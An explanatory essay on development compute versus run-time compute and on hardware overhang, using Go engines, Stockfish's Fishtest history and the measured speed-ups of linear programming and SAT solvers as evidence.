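# Does making modest computers capable require heavy computation first?

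## The question and the kinds of computation it involves

The computation a program needs to run can differ greatly from the computation used to produce it. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is an example. A player downloads a finished neural network, a long list of numbers (its parameters) that the computer uses to turn a board position into likely good moves and a forecast of the winner. The network then runs on the player's own computer. Three versions of KataGo use a graphics card, and a fourth needs only an ordinary processor. Producing the network took much more computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a main training run that kept about 27 V100s (graphics processors built for data centres) busy for 19 days, or about 1.4 years of work for a single V100. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo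 networks took more than 15,000 processor-days on the same measure, or about 41 years for a single chip.

Whether the heavy computation has to come first matters well beyond Go. A modest machine is one that an individual can own, such as a 1990s home computer or a gaming PC of the 2020s. If a clever enough programmer could write a highly capable program for such a machine using only thought and the machine itself, the world may already have a hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers could do a task if anyone knew the right software. The capability could then arrive as soon as somebody has the idea. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a similar claim about a home computer of 1995. But if the idea comes only after years of work on big machines, modest machines can't gain the capability until that work is done.

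### Run-time, training and development compute

Researchers use "compute" as a noun for computation and count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Run-time compute is what a finished program uses while doing its task. Training compute is what it takes to fit one model's parameters to data. Development compute is everything that people spent to arrive at a program or method: experiments, failed attempts, tuning, testing, data that other programs generated, and any larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller one learned from. (The term for training a small model on a larger one's outputs is distillation.)

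People who quote the cost of a model often mean only its final training run. In its breakdown of OpenAI's spending, the research organisation Epoch AI defines this as the run that produced the released version, excluding the experimental "derisking runs" before it. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, generated data, basic research and models that were never released. These percentages are shares of money, and the final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave processors idle more often than a final run does.

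Invented figures can illustrate the rough amounts of computation involved. Suppose a gaming PC that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s runs a program that names the bird in a photograph.

| Item | FLOP | Time on that one PC |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one bird (run-time compute) | 10¹⁰ | a thousandth of a second |
| Final training run (training compute) | 10¹⁸ | 28 hours |
| 200 trial runs, each a quarter of the final size | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 58 days |
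| A design that failed | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 35 days |
| Labels for 10 million photographs from a teacher model | 10¹⁹ | 12 days |
| Training the teacher model | 10²¹ | 3.2 years |
| All development compute | 1.09 × 10²¹ | 3.5 years |

Developing the bird program took about a thousand times as much computation as its final training run, and about a hundred billion times as much as naming one bird. Nearly all of that computation went into the teacher, and how much of the teacher's share to count is open to dispute. If another firm had trained the teacher years earlier for its own purposes, one might attribute only a small part of that computation to the bird program, or none. But when the question is what had to come first, all of it counts, because the teacher produced the labels. However, volunteers could have labelled ten million photographs by hand, with almost no computation.

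The last column reflects a distinction that Peter Barnett (2025) draws in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* between total operations and hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available machines can perform. One gaming PC could do all the computation in the ledger in three and a half years, and 1,300 of them could do it in a day. A large total therefore requires either a large machine or a long time. Some work needs high capacity even if its total is small. For example, a method for spreading one training run over many processors may take few operations to test, but nobody can test it without the processors.

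### Measuring an improvement in software

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets people reach the same result with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "software progress" instead, since much of the saving may come from better training data. In Go, ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, reached its top level after about 74 V100-years of training. KataGo, which also learned by playing against itself, passed that level after 1.4 V100-years, a roughly fiftyfold reduction.

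That factor is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match an innovation's result without using it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe the calculation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compare the performance of a model trained without the innovation, using compute C, with that of a model that has the innovation and the same C. They then estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to reach the new score. The gain is C′/C. For Go, C is 1.4 processor-years, C′ is 74, and the innovation is all of Wu's changes together. The calculation assumes that every run uses no more compute than its method requires. ELF's run may have used more, in which case part of the fifty-fold gain reflects that excess rather than Wu's changes.

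The compute-equivalent gain from a new method can also change with the amount of computation used, usually growing with it. Such a method is called a scale-dependent innovation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Suppose errors fall in proportion to C⁻ᵃ under the old method and C⁻ᵇ under the new one, with b larger than a, and the methods perform equally well at some amount C₀. Setting the errors equal gives f(C) = (C/C₀)^(1 − a/b). If a is three-quarters of b, the gain is 1 at C₀ (no gain at all) and 10 at ten thousand times C₀. A method that greatly improves results in a data centre can thus offer no gain on a modest computer.

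The direction of the comparison also matters. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes the extra computation that old methods would need to match new ones from the computation that new methods save in matching old ones. People often confuse the two. The fiftyfold figure is a saving at ELF's level of play. The extra computation that ELF's method would need to match the later KataGo networks is a different figure, possibly a far larger one. For someone with a small computer, the saving is usually more relevant.

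### Used, cheapest, necessary

Facebook used 74 processor-years to train ELF. That much computation was necessary only if nothing else would have worked, and KataGo is a counterexample, since it reached at least the same strength with a fiftieth of the computation. Training ELF this way may still have been Facebook's most efficient option at the time, counting its engineers' months as well as its processors. A company with 2,000 processors at hand can sensibly use them to save its staff some thinking, and heavy use is then mostly a sign that processors were readily available.

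Records of how much computation researchers used are poor evidence of how much they needed. Barnett added up the computation that published papers report for their experiments. His totals are a lower bound on what the researchers used, because papers leave out failed runs and the earlier work they build on. But the innovations may have required less than these totals. Barnett expects that if computation were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

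KataGo used little computation, but it built on work that had used much more. Wu started from AlphaZero's procedure, which DeepMind had already shown to work in Go with a run of about 41 years' worth of computation on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. He also borrowed a detail from SAI, another replication. Someone might have put 1.4 processor-years into this recipe without knowing that it could lead to superhuman play, but they would have had less reason to expect success. Denain and Wu describe a general pattern among AI companies, in which a follower can skip much of the exploration by learning from the leaders what works, or merely that the thing is possible. A second attempt that uses little computation proves that the product never required the larger amount, but it leaves open whether the first discovery did.

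It is hard to show that heavy computation must come first, because that is a claim about every method anyone might have tried. One method that succeeds with little computation disproves it, and no number of successes with heavy computation can rule out such a method, since it may exist without anyone having looked for it.

### How earlier computation can improve a program

One route to making modest computers capable is to try many ideas. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) asks why algorithms have improved about as fast as the machines they run on. The explanation he finds most consistent with what he had heard about algorithm design is that decent ideas are always plentiful, but limited hardware makes most of them hard to explore, so faster machines let people explore more of them. Such a search produces an idea, often short enough to write on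 a page, that somebody could in principle have found without the search.

Tuning and testing a single idea can also take a great deal of computation. A method with a dozen settings may work under only a few combinations, and a method that does well in a small trial may do badly at full size, so its inventors run it many times. These runs give them good settings and reason to trust them. The settings are short, so a lucky guess could replace the search. Someone who guessed the right settings would have no reason to trust them without testing, but the program would still work.

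Sometimes people already know the better method but cannot run it, a possibility that Hanson added to his post later. Methods differ in their overhead and in how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 1,000n, the new one is faster only when n is above 1,000, and people whose machines cannot handle problems of that size have no reason to switch. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the available hardware and software have often determined which research ideas succeed, and have made good ideas look like failures. Bigger machines can then make those ideas practical. Small machines also benefit if a method needs heavy computation only in training, because a large machine can do the training once and everybody can use the result. If the method needs heavy computation at run time, a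 small machine still cannot run it.

The results of computation can also be stored in the product as numbers. KataGo played 4.2 million games against itself in its main run, and the training process distilled its parameters from those games. Nobody could have guessed those parameters or worked them out on paper. The case for needing computation beforehand is strongest for stored results like these, but that doesn't settle how much they need. Wu mentions that several people had used his code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level within days on single graphics processors.

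### A common cause?

In each of these routes, computation improves software. But the similar growth rates that Hanson noticed in hardware and algorithms would also appear if some other factor drove both. One possibility he considers is that both are digital technologies, which suit formal reasoning. Another is that the people who design them rely on software tools. Other possibilities are economic growth and the speed at which researchers learn from each other. Most of these explanations are too broad. Hanson notes that many digital technologies have grown much more slowly, and a general cause such as economic growth should have sped up other technologies too.

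Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* tentatively favors the view that hardware drives software progress. It argues that purely theoretical insights would give no reason for software and hardware to improve at the same rate, whereas insights that need scale before anyone can adopt them, and experiments that consume computation, would both tie software to hardware. This comparison leaves out the possibility that a common cause drives both, so it cannot rule that out. Hanson's version of the view makes a prediction that could. By 2013, the speed of machines that work through one step at a time had stopped rising quickly, while machines that do many steps in parallel were still improving. If hardware drives algorithms, parallel algorithms should have kept improving at their earlier pace while serial ones slowed. A common cause gives no reason to expect that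 difference.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent AI algorithms may favour large scale because developers were scaling up and so developed methods to suit. If so, researchers with only small computers would have developed different algorithms, some of which might have worked better on those computers than today's do. Barnett likewise thinks it plausible that strict limits on computation would push researchers towards methods that need less of it.

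### The test for each case

Three questions settle what any particular program, method or organism is worth as evidence.

1. What ran on the small machine? The answer should name the machine and its date, and say how well the program did there. A 1990s home computer and a gaming PC of the 2020s are both modest, and very different.
2. What had people (or, for a brain, evolution) computed beforehand? This includes trial runs, teacher models and results taken over from others, as far as anyone knows them. A figure for the final training run alone is too low.
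3. Could anyone have found the result without that computation? It counts in favour if the idea is older than the big machines, if it is short enough to guess, or if somebody later got the same result with far less. It counts against if people tried at small scale and failed, or if the result consists of millions of stored numbers. A later, cheaper success is stronger evidence when its makers did not already know from the expensive one what would work.

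## Chess engines: champion-level play on a 1994 processor

A chess engine chooses its moves by searching. It works through the possible moves from the current position, the replies to them and the replies to those, and at the end of each line it applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores the position. Programmers call each position the engine visits a node, and nodes per second measures how fast an engine runs on a particular machine. The engine with more nodes per second is not necessarily the better player, because the other may spend three times as long on each position and judge it far more accurately.

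Elo ratings measure playing strength. If two players' ratings differ by d, the stronger player is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 corresponds to 64% of the points and a lead of 400 to 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter. Engines mostly play engines and people mostly play people, so an engine's rating of 2,850 is only roughly comparable to a grandmaster's.

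In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,850. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with thirty 120 MHz processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. A good home computer of that year had one 300 MHz Pentium II. Chess programs have improved a great deal since, which raises the question of whether such a home computer could have beaten him with better software.

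### Stockfish on slow machines

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of a free chess engine that was already among the strongest, would play on older computers. He simulated slower hardware by limiting how many positions the program could search, and had it play about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older engines. He then used old benchmarks to work out which processors could search that many positions in tournament play. Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 on 2020 hardware and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop. It fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, and Intel's 100 MHz 486-DX4, a home-computer processor from 1994, runs about 70 million.

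Hippke repeated the experiment a year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), with a method that is easier to check. He started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3,302 points on a public list, for play at 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Athlon 64 processor. On that machine, the program had 22.5 seconds per move and searched about 777,000 positions per second, or 17.5 million per move. He then played it against a copy with half the time, subtracted the points the copy lost, and repeated the process for twelve halvings in all. The last column below is calculated from his figure of 6,200 positions per second for Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995.

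| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Time needed on the 1995 Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 47 minutes |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 3 minutes |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 44 seconds |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 22 seconds |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 11 seconds |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 3 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 0.7 seconds |

Hippke read 1997 off his new chart as the year when ordinary hardware could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level, three years later than in his first post. An earlier date seems to fit his own numbers better. Interpolating in his table gives about 83,000 positions per move for a rating of 2,850. The 1995 Pentium searches that many in 13 seconds, and a tournament game (40 moves in two hours) allows three minutes per move. The 1997 date would follow only if the machine had a few seconds per move at most. His list has no speed for the 486-DX4, but it has 1,000 positions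 per second for a 386 of 1989, so 4,000 is a reasonable guess for the 486. At that speed the 486 would need 21 seconds per move, well under three minutes, so the claim about 1994 holds.

One reason for caution is that the starting rating comes from games between engines. Hippke also kept the memory constant, although a 486 with the usual 128 megabytes would have been rare (he estimates that memory changes the rating by only a few points). Very old processors also require the program to be recompiled for a smaller set of instructions, which makes it somewhat slower or faster. On the other hand, games between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so Stockfish 8 probably loses less on slow machines than the table shows.

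Commercial chess programs reached Kasparov's level on home computers in about 2005 or 2006. Hippke therefore puts the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. The lower end fits his speed figures better, because Stockfish 8 runs about 116 times faster on a 2004 Athlon 64 than on the 1995 Pentium.

The overhang shrinks on slower machines. Halving the search lowers Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points at the top of the range and by 335 at the bottom, and Hippke remarks that no algorithm can do much on very slow hardware. But within the range that matters here, newer software lost less strength than older software when it searched less. When the search was cut from roughly 4 million positions per move to 65,000, Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, lost 713 points and Stockfish 8 lost 466. One would expect the opposite if Stockfish's improvements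 were scale-dependent, meaning that they helped mainly with heavy computation. Part of the difference may come from draws, which become more common as play improves and compress ratings at the top. Hippke notes that developers test with very fast games, in which an engine searches a few million positions per move, so they have some reason to make it play well at that amount of search. He thinks nobody optimises for performance below that, so testing habits can explain the difference only at the upper end of the range.

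### Old engines on fast machines

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Hippke to run the reverse experiment and test how much an old engine would gain from a modern computer. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke chose Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005, and ran it overnight against a current Stockfish on the same modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so Rebel was still far weaker on modern hardware, and Hippke could not compute a rating for it. He had expected about one draw in 2,199 games, based on a gap of 1,129 points on a rating list where Rebel runs on an old PC. The Elo formula gives about one draw in 330 games for that gap. By that formula, a thousand straight losses put the true gap above roughly 1,130 points with 95% confidence, though the formula is not very reliable at such extremes.

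Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play level with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good home processor grew about eightfold, so software gained five doublings and hardware three. Hippke, like Katja Grace in an earlier study of chess and Go, also divided the gain in rating between the two, and credited hardware with 30 to 50% of it. The 30% is probably the better figure. It compares the gain from hardware with the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found in games between their own versions, whereas the 50% uses a 379-point gap from a list of many engines, on which differences between related engines come out smaller. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less per side, so the result may differ in slower play.

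Christiano used Hippke's curves to estimate how much later software or later hardware would have helped a competitor in 1995, when Fritz won the world computer championship. He concluded that a competitor with software from twenty years later could have won while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner. With modern hardware and the old software, the saving would have been far more than 1,000-fold. Hippke's speeds support the second figure, since a 2021 home processor runs Stockfish 8 about 11,500 times faster than the 1995 Pentium does.

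Rebel's rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium gives a rough check on the first. In three minutes, the same machine could have searched 1.3 million positions with Stockfish 8, which needs only about 16,000 per move to reach that rating. If Rebel earned its rating at three minutes per move, Stockfish 8 could match it with about one-eightieth of the computation. That factor of 80 is not far from 50, given that the two ratings come from different lists.

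Christiano added that software looks much more important than hardware if the target is the play of 2015 instead of 1995, because no practical amount of computation would bring the old programs to that level. He also expected a much larger saving than 50-fold when the comparison is with Deep Blue. At the level of the 1995 champion, better software saved a lot of computation, but much less than faster chips provided.

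### What Fishtest computed

Stockfish has contained a neural network since version 12. Christiano chose version 8 for his comparison so that he could leave out development and count only the computation the program uses while playing. That choice excludes the training of networks, but when version 8 came out in 2016, Stockfish's developers had already been relying on donated computers for more than three years.

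Stockfish's developers test changes with a system called Fishtest. A developer submits a patch, or proposed change to the program. A volunteer's computer then downloads the source code of the current and patched versions, compiles both, plays them against each other from a set of openings, and uploads the results, according to Fishtest's introduction. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the system to early 2013 and lists 1,130 testers and 162 developers by June 2018. By version 16 of Stockfish, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores at once, according to the release note.

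A statistical rule called the sequential probability ratio test determines how many games a patch gets. After each batch, the server calculates how much more likely the results would be if the patch added a chosen number of Elo points than if it added nothing. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the patch passes once this ratio reaches 19 to 1 and fails once it drops to 1 to 19. Until then, volunteers keep running games. Hopeless patches tend to fail early, which saves many games.

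Even so, detecting a small improvement can take tens of thousands of games. A patch that adds two Elo points raises the expected score against the old version from 50% to 50.3%. Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* estimates that equal opponents draw 64% of their games, which gives the score of a single game a standard deviation of about 0.3. The standard deviation of the average over n games is 0.3/√n, so it takes about 43,000 games to reduce it to half the patch's edge. At one minute per side, the time control of Fishtest's longer tests, those games take one processor core 60 days. A patch worth 20 points needs only about 430 games, or 14 hours, because the number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement.

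By autumn 2026 Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time on over 10.3 billion games, an average of 64 seconds per game. A tester in the forum thread *Stockfish 8* ran that version on a PC at about 2 million positions per second. If a 486 from 1994 searches 4,000 per second, a modern core is 500 times faster.

| Task | One modern core | One 486 |
|---|---|---|
| An average Fishtest game | 64 seconds | 9 hours |
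| Testing a 20-point improvement | 14 hours | 10 months |
| Testing a 2-point improvement | 60 days | 80 years |
| All of Fishtest up to 2026 | 20,900 years | 10 million years |

Running day and night, the 486 could play about a thousand games of Fishtest's average length in a year. Most of Fishtest's total came after version 8, when the network of volunteers had grown. Even if only 1% of that total went into version 8, a single 486 would have needed about 100,000 years to do that much.

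A programmer with a 486 could have played much faster test games. At one second per move, the machine could play roughly 250,000 games in a year, enough to test six patches worth two points each. But it would search only 4,000 positions per move, and a change that helps at that depth may do nothing, or even hurt, in a tournament game with 700,000. Fishtest's short games allow 15 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. At that speed, a modern core searches about 700,000 positions per move, the same as a 486 in three minutes. The volunteers were therefore unintentionally tuning Stockfish for about the amount of search that a 1994 home computer could do in a tournament.

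Developing Stockfish 8 did take computation, of a kind that matters for small machines. In the release note for version 8, Stockfish's developers thank the people who gave processor time and say that they accept no other donations. In the note for version 12, they describe the evaluation formula of that period as "handcrafted by experts, tested and tuned using fishtest".

Hair measured how much Stockfish improved in those years by having 57 versions each play 100 games against every other version, 159,600 games in all. Version 8 finished 462 points above version 2.3.1, the last release before Fishtest. That figure is too high because the versions played only each other. The gap between versions 3 and 13 is smaller on a rating list that includes many engines, and if the 462 points shrink in the same proportion, about 280 remain.

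### The network that replaced the formula

In 2020 Stockfish's developers began replacing the handmade formula with a small neural network called an NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu had invented this type of network two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. An ordinary move changes only a few inputs, so the program saves the result of the first and largest layer and adds or subtracts the terms that changed, instead of recomputing the whole layer. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor to apply it to millions of positions.

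The numbers inside the network were set by training on positions with scores attached. For version 12, the developers used millions of positions that engines had evaluated by search. Later they used data from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's method, in which a large network plays against itself on graphics processors and learns from the games. Stockfish's note for version 14 credits a collaboration with Leela's team for part of that version's improvement, and the note for version 17 calls Leela's data "essential". By Stockfish 18, the developers could train on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

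This is distillation with Leela as the teacher, so everything Leela's volunteers computed counts towards the small network's development compute. The parameters are also a stored result, like KataGo's. The large networks are poorly suited to old machines. Hippke found in his 2020 experiment that Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a slow processor, and that some old machines might not be able to run it at all.

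### A champion at 100 positions per second

In Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?*, a player who signs as EvilNalu tested how little computation a program with such a network needs to play like a champion. EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer with the sort of chip that cheap phones had fifteen years earlier, where it searched 2,200 positions per second. Its first opponent was Fritz Bahrain, which had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Fritz ran on a single core of a modern PC, at about the speed reported for the machine that Kramnik had faced, and lost badly.

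EvilNalu then slowed the Pi to 1,600 positions per second and, for technical reasons, changed the opponent to Stockfish 1.0 of 2008. He rated Stockfish 1.0 at 2,850 points because it had done slightly better than Fritz in a trial match. It searched 1.8 million positions per second and had 90 minutes plus a minute per move. On the Pi, Stockfish 17.1 with a thirtieth of that time, equivalent to searching about 50 positions per second for the full time, scored 36 out of 100, a performance of about 2,750. With a fifteenth, equivalent to about 100 positions per second, it scored 59.5 and performed at about 2,900.

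A 100-game match leaves an error of about 60 rating points either way, and the rating scale depends on Fritz's single drawn match with Kramnik. The direct comparison between the two versions of Stockfish does not depend on that scale. At 100 positions per second, the newer version played slightly better than the older one while searching about 17,000 times fewer positions. But it does more work on each position. On EvilNalu's machines, Stockfish 17.1 searches about 35% as many positions per second as version 6. If version 1.0 was about as fast as version 6, the computation needed fell about 6,000-fold over 17 years.

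That is far above Christiano's factor of 50, but the two don't conflict. Fritz in 1995 played hundreds of rating points below Kasparov on a slow machine, where extra search still added a lot. Stockfish 1.0 ran on a fast processor and searched around 270 million positions per move, and at that depth each further doubling adds little. An old program therefore needs an enormous amount of computation to gain the last few hundred points, while newer software needs far less. In 2020 Hippke guessed that future algorithms would save less than a factor of 1,000 on slow hardware.

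Counting positions makes the network look better than it is on very old machines, though. EvilNalu estimates that a 386 would run Stockfish 17.1 at about 350 positions per second and that a 286 from the 1980s might manage 100. But he points out that a 286 has far too little memory for the network and works with only 16-bit numbers. Another user reported that Stockfish 6, which has no network, ran on a real 386 at about 1,000 positions per second.

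### Which gains needed mass testing

Much of what makes Stockfish strong is older than the 486. Its search uses the alpha-beta method, which programmers worked out in the 1950s and 1960s. Once the engine finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it skips the remaining replies. If each position offers 35 moves, looking eight moves deep means about 2 trillion final positions. Alpha-beta gets the same answer from about 3 million of them if it tries the best moves first. Anyone can work out this saving of several hundred thousandfold with pencil and paper. By the late 1960s, programs also kept tables of positions they had already searched, and by the 1970s they had methods for trying promising moves first. By the early 1990s, they used null-move pruning, in which the engine lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if its own position is still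 good enough.

Some later ideas also take only a few lines of code. In the mid-2000s, engines began to reduce the search depth for moves that seemed likely to be bad. A programmer in 1994 could have written this, but it would have been harder to specify how much to reduce the depth, for which moves and at what depth to do so. Developers use Fishtest to answer thousands of questions of this kind.

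The two differ so much in computation because small gains, like Fishtest's, take far more games to confirm than large ones. Gaining Hair's 462 points in steps of 20 would take about 23 successful patches and two weeks on a single modern core, or some 19 years on a 486. In steps of two points, the same gain would take 38 years on a modern core, or 19,000 years on a 486, even if no patch failed. People in 1994 owned far more than 19,000 home computers, so a network of volunteers could in principle have done the testing then, but it would still have been heavy computation.

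Engines also improved quickly before Fishtest existed. A participant in Hair's thread posted old rating lists that show Rybka, a privately developed program, more than 100 points ahead of its nearest rival in 2006 and about 150 ahead two years later. Hair recalls that engine developers were only then starting to accept proper testing methods and that few testing tools existed. He thinks building a strong engine has since changed from a mixture of art and computer science into engineering.

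Stockfish 2.3.1, which was developed without Fishtest, might have played on a 486 at anywhere from strong master level to Kasparov's level. These estimates come from taking Hippke's ratings for version 8 and subtracting the gain since version 2.3.1, which was somewhere between 280 and 462 points. Hippke's second experiment gives version 8 about 3,140 points at 700,000 positions per move, which puts the older version at about 2,680 to 2,860. The first experiment gives version 8 only 2,850 on the 486, which puts the older version at 2,390 to 2,570. Grandmaster strength on a 1994 home computer probably did not require mass testing, but beating the champion may have. Version 2.3.1 also had some help from computation, since its developers wrote and tested it on 2012 PCs that were hundreds of times faster than a 486.

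## Equation solvers and classical algorithms

Factories, airlines and oil companies make many of their plans by linear programming, a way of finding the cheapest plan when all costs and limits are linear (twice as much of something costs twice as much). An early problem was to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of nine nutrients, choosing from 77 foods. Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), in *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, recount that the economist George Stigler got the cost down to $39.93 a year by informed guessing. In 1947 ten people with desk calculators took 120 person-days to find the true minimum, $39.69, using the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented that year. The plans that respect all the limits form a solid with flat faces, and one of its corners is a cheapest plan. The method starts at a corner and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner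 until no neighbour is cheaper.

The best-known figure for progress in algorithms comes from a much larger problem of this type. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes a White House advisory report that gives a 43-million-fold speed-up on one production-planning problem over 15 years. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

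### Where the 43 million comes from

The White House's advisers got the figure from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin, whose lecture slides credit Robert Bixby with much of their information. Bixby is a founder of CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading commercial solvers (programs for problems like these). *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes the experiment. In November 2002, Bixby started running the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. It took 29.8 days on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times as fast as the first.

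Probably nobody ran the problem on a computer from 1988. Grötschel's figure for that year, 82 years of computing, is almost exactly 1,000 times Bixby's measurement of 29.8 days, so it looks like he multiplied that measurement by an estimate of how much processors had improved. The same multiplication gives a time for the 2003 software on a 1988 computer.

| | 1988 software | 2003 software |
|---|---|---|
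| 1988 computer (calculated) | 82 years | 16 hours |
| 2003 computer (measured) | 29.8 days | 59 seconds |

On these figures, the old computer with the new software would have been more than 40 times faster than the new computer with the old software. But the old computer would have needed more memory than most home computers had in 1988, because storing just one eight-byte number for each variable takes 12.7 megabytes.

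### How typical the example is

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks Grötschel very likely chose this problem because it shows a large speed-up. Speed-ups on other problems were much smaller. In a talk, Bixby (2009) listed a next-day planning problem that took CPLEX more than 40 hours in 1988, 18 minutes in 1994 and 12 minutes in 2004. CPLEX became at least 200 times faster on this problem, with nearly all of the gain in the first six years.

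Averages over many problems are also lower. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews the earlier studies, including one in which Bixby credited machines and algorithms with gains of about a thousandfold each between 1987 and 2001. Between 1997 and 2001, the average gain from software over 677 problems was only 2.3-fold, but it was more than 20-fold for problems with over 500,000 constraints. Someone whose computer could hold only small problems therefore benefited much less from the improvements.

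If some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as a number of aircraft, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program and is usually much harder. A solver first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. If the answer is 3.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one with at most three and one with at least four, and it drops any subproblem that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. Bixby calculates a 29,530-fold speed-up for CPLEX between 1991 and 2007 by multiplying the gains from each version to the next. With Gurobi's later gains, the total exceeds a million. He estimates that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine.

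That would be a very large hardware overhang, but its size depends heavily on the method of averaging. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, apparently on the same set of problems, in which the newer version was 68 times faster on average. This figure is too low, because the old version solved only 15% of the problems within the 30,000-second limit, and nobody knows how long the rest would have taken. Bixby's figure probably combines early gains on problems that early versions could handle with later gains on harder ones, so it may not describe the gain on any single problem.

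In their own tests, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest solver for each problem from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020. Hardware became about 20 times faster, algorithms for linear programs nine times faster, and algorithms for mixed-integer programs 50 times faster. The last figure leaves out much of the progress, because they counted separately the 149 problems in a 2017 collection that none of the old solvers could finish within a day. However, the results may also favor the newer solvers, because developers had tuned them on these same collections.

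### New solvers on an old computer

Bixby calculated his comparison across decades, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) used an actual old computer for a similar one in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list, such as "A or not B", is met. A hundred variables can be set in about 10³⁰ ways, so a solver has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them.

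One team consisted of three solvers from 2016 to 2019, running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. The other team's three solvers, from 1996 to 2003, ran on a 2019 server. Each solver got 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. For comparison, Fichte and colleagues also ran the old solvers on the old machine and the new ones on the new machine.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
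|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| Old solvers, at least one succeeds | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| New solvers, at least one succeeds | 124 | 198 |

On average, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. The new solvers or the new computer alone added 37 problems to the original 87, but both together added 111. Much of what the new solvers can do therefore depends on the new hardware. MapleSat, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved 195 problems on the server but only 77 on the old PC, fewer than either of the other new solvers solved there. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect it is partly because MapleSat's developers tuned it for modern machines.

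The test probably favours the new software a little. The test problems come from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers have often used this collection to tune their solvers. The old PC also had 1.5 gigabytes of memory, which was a lot for 1999, although no solver could use more than 512 megabytes.

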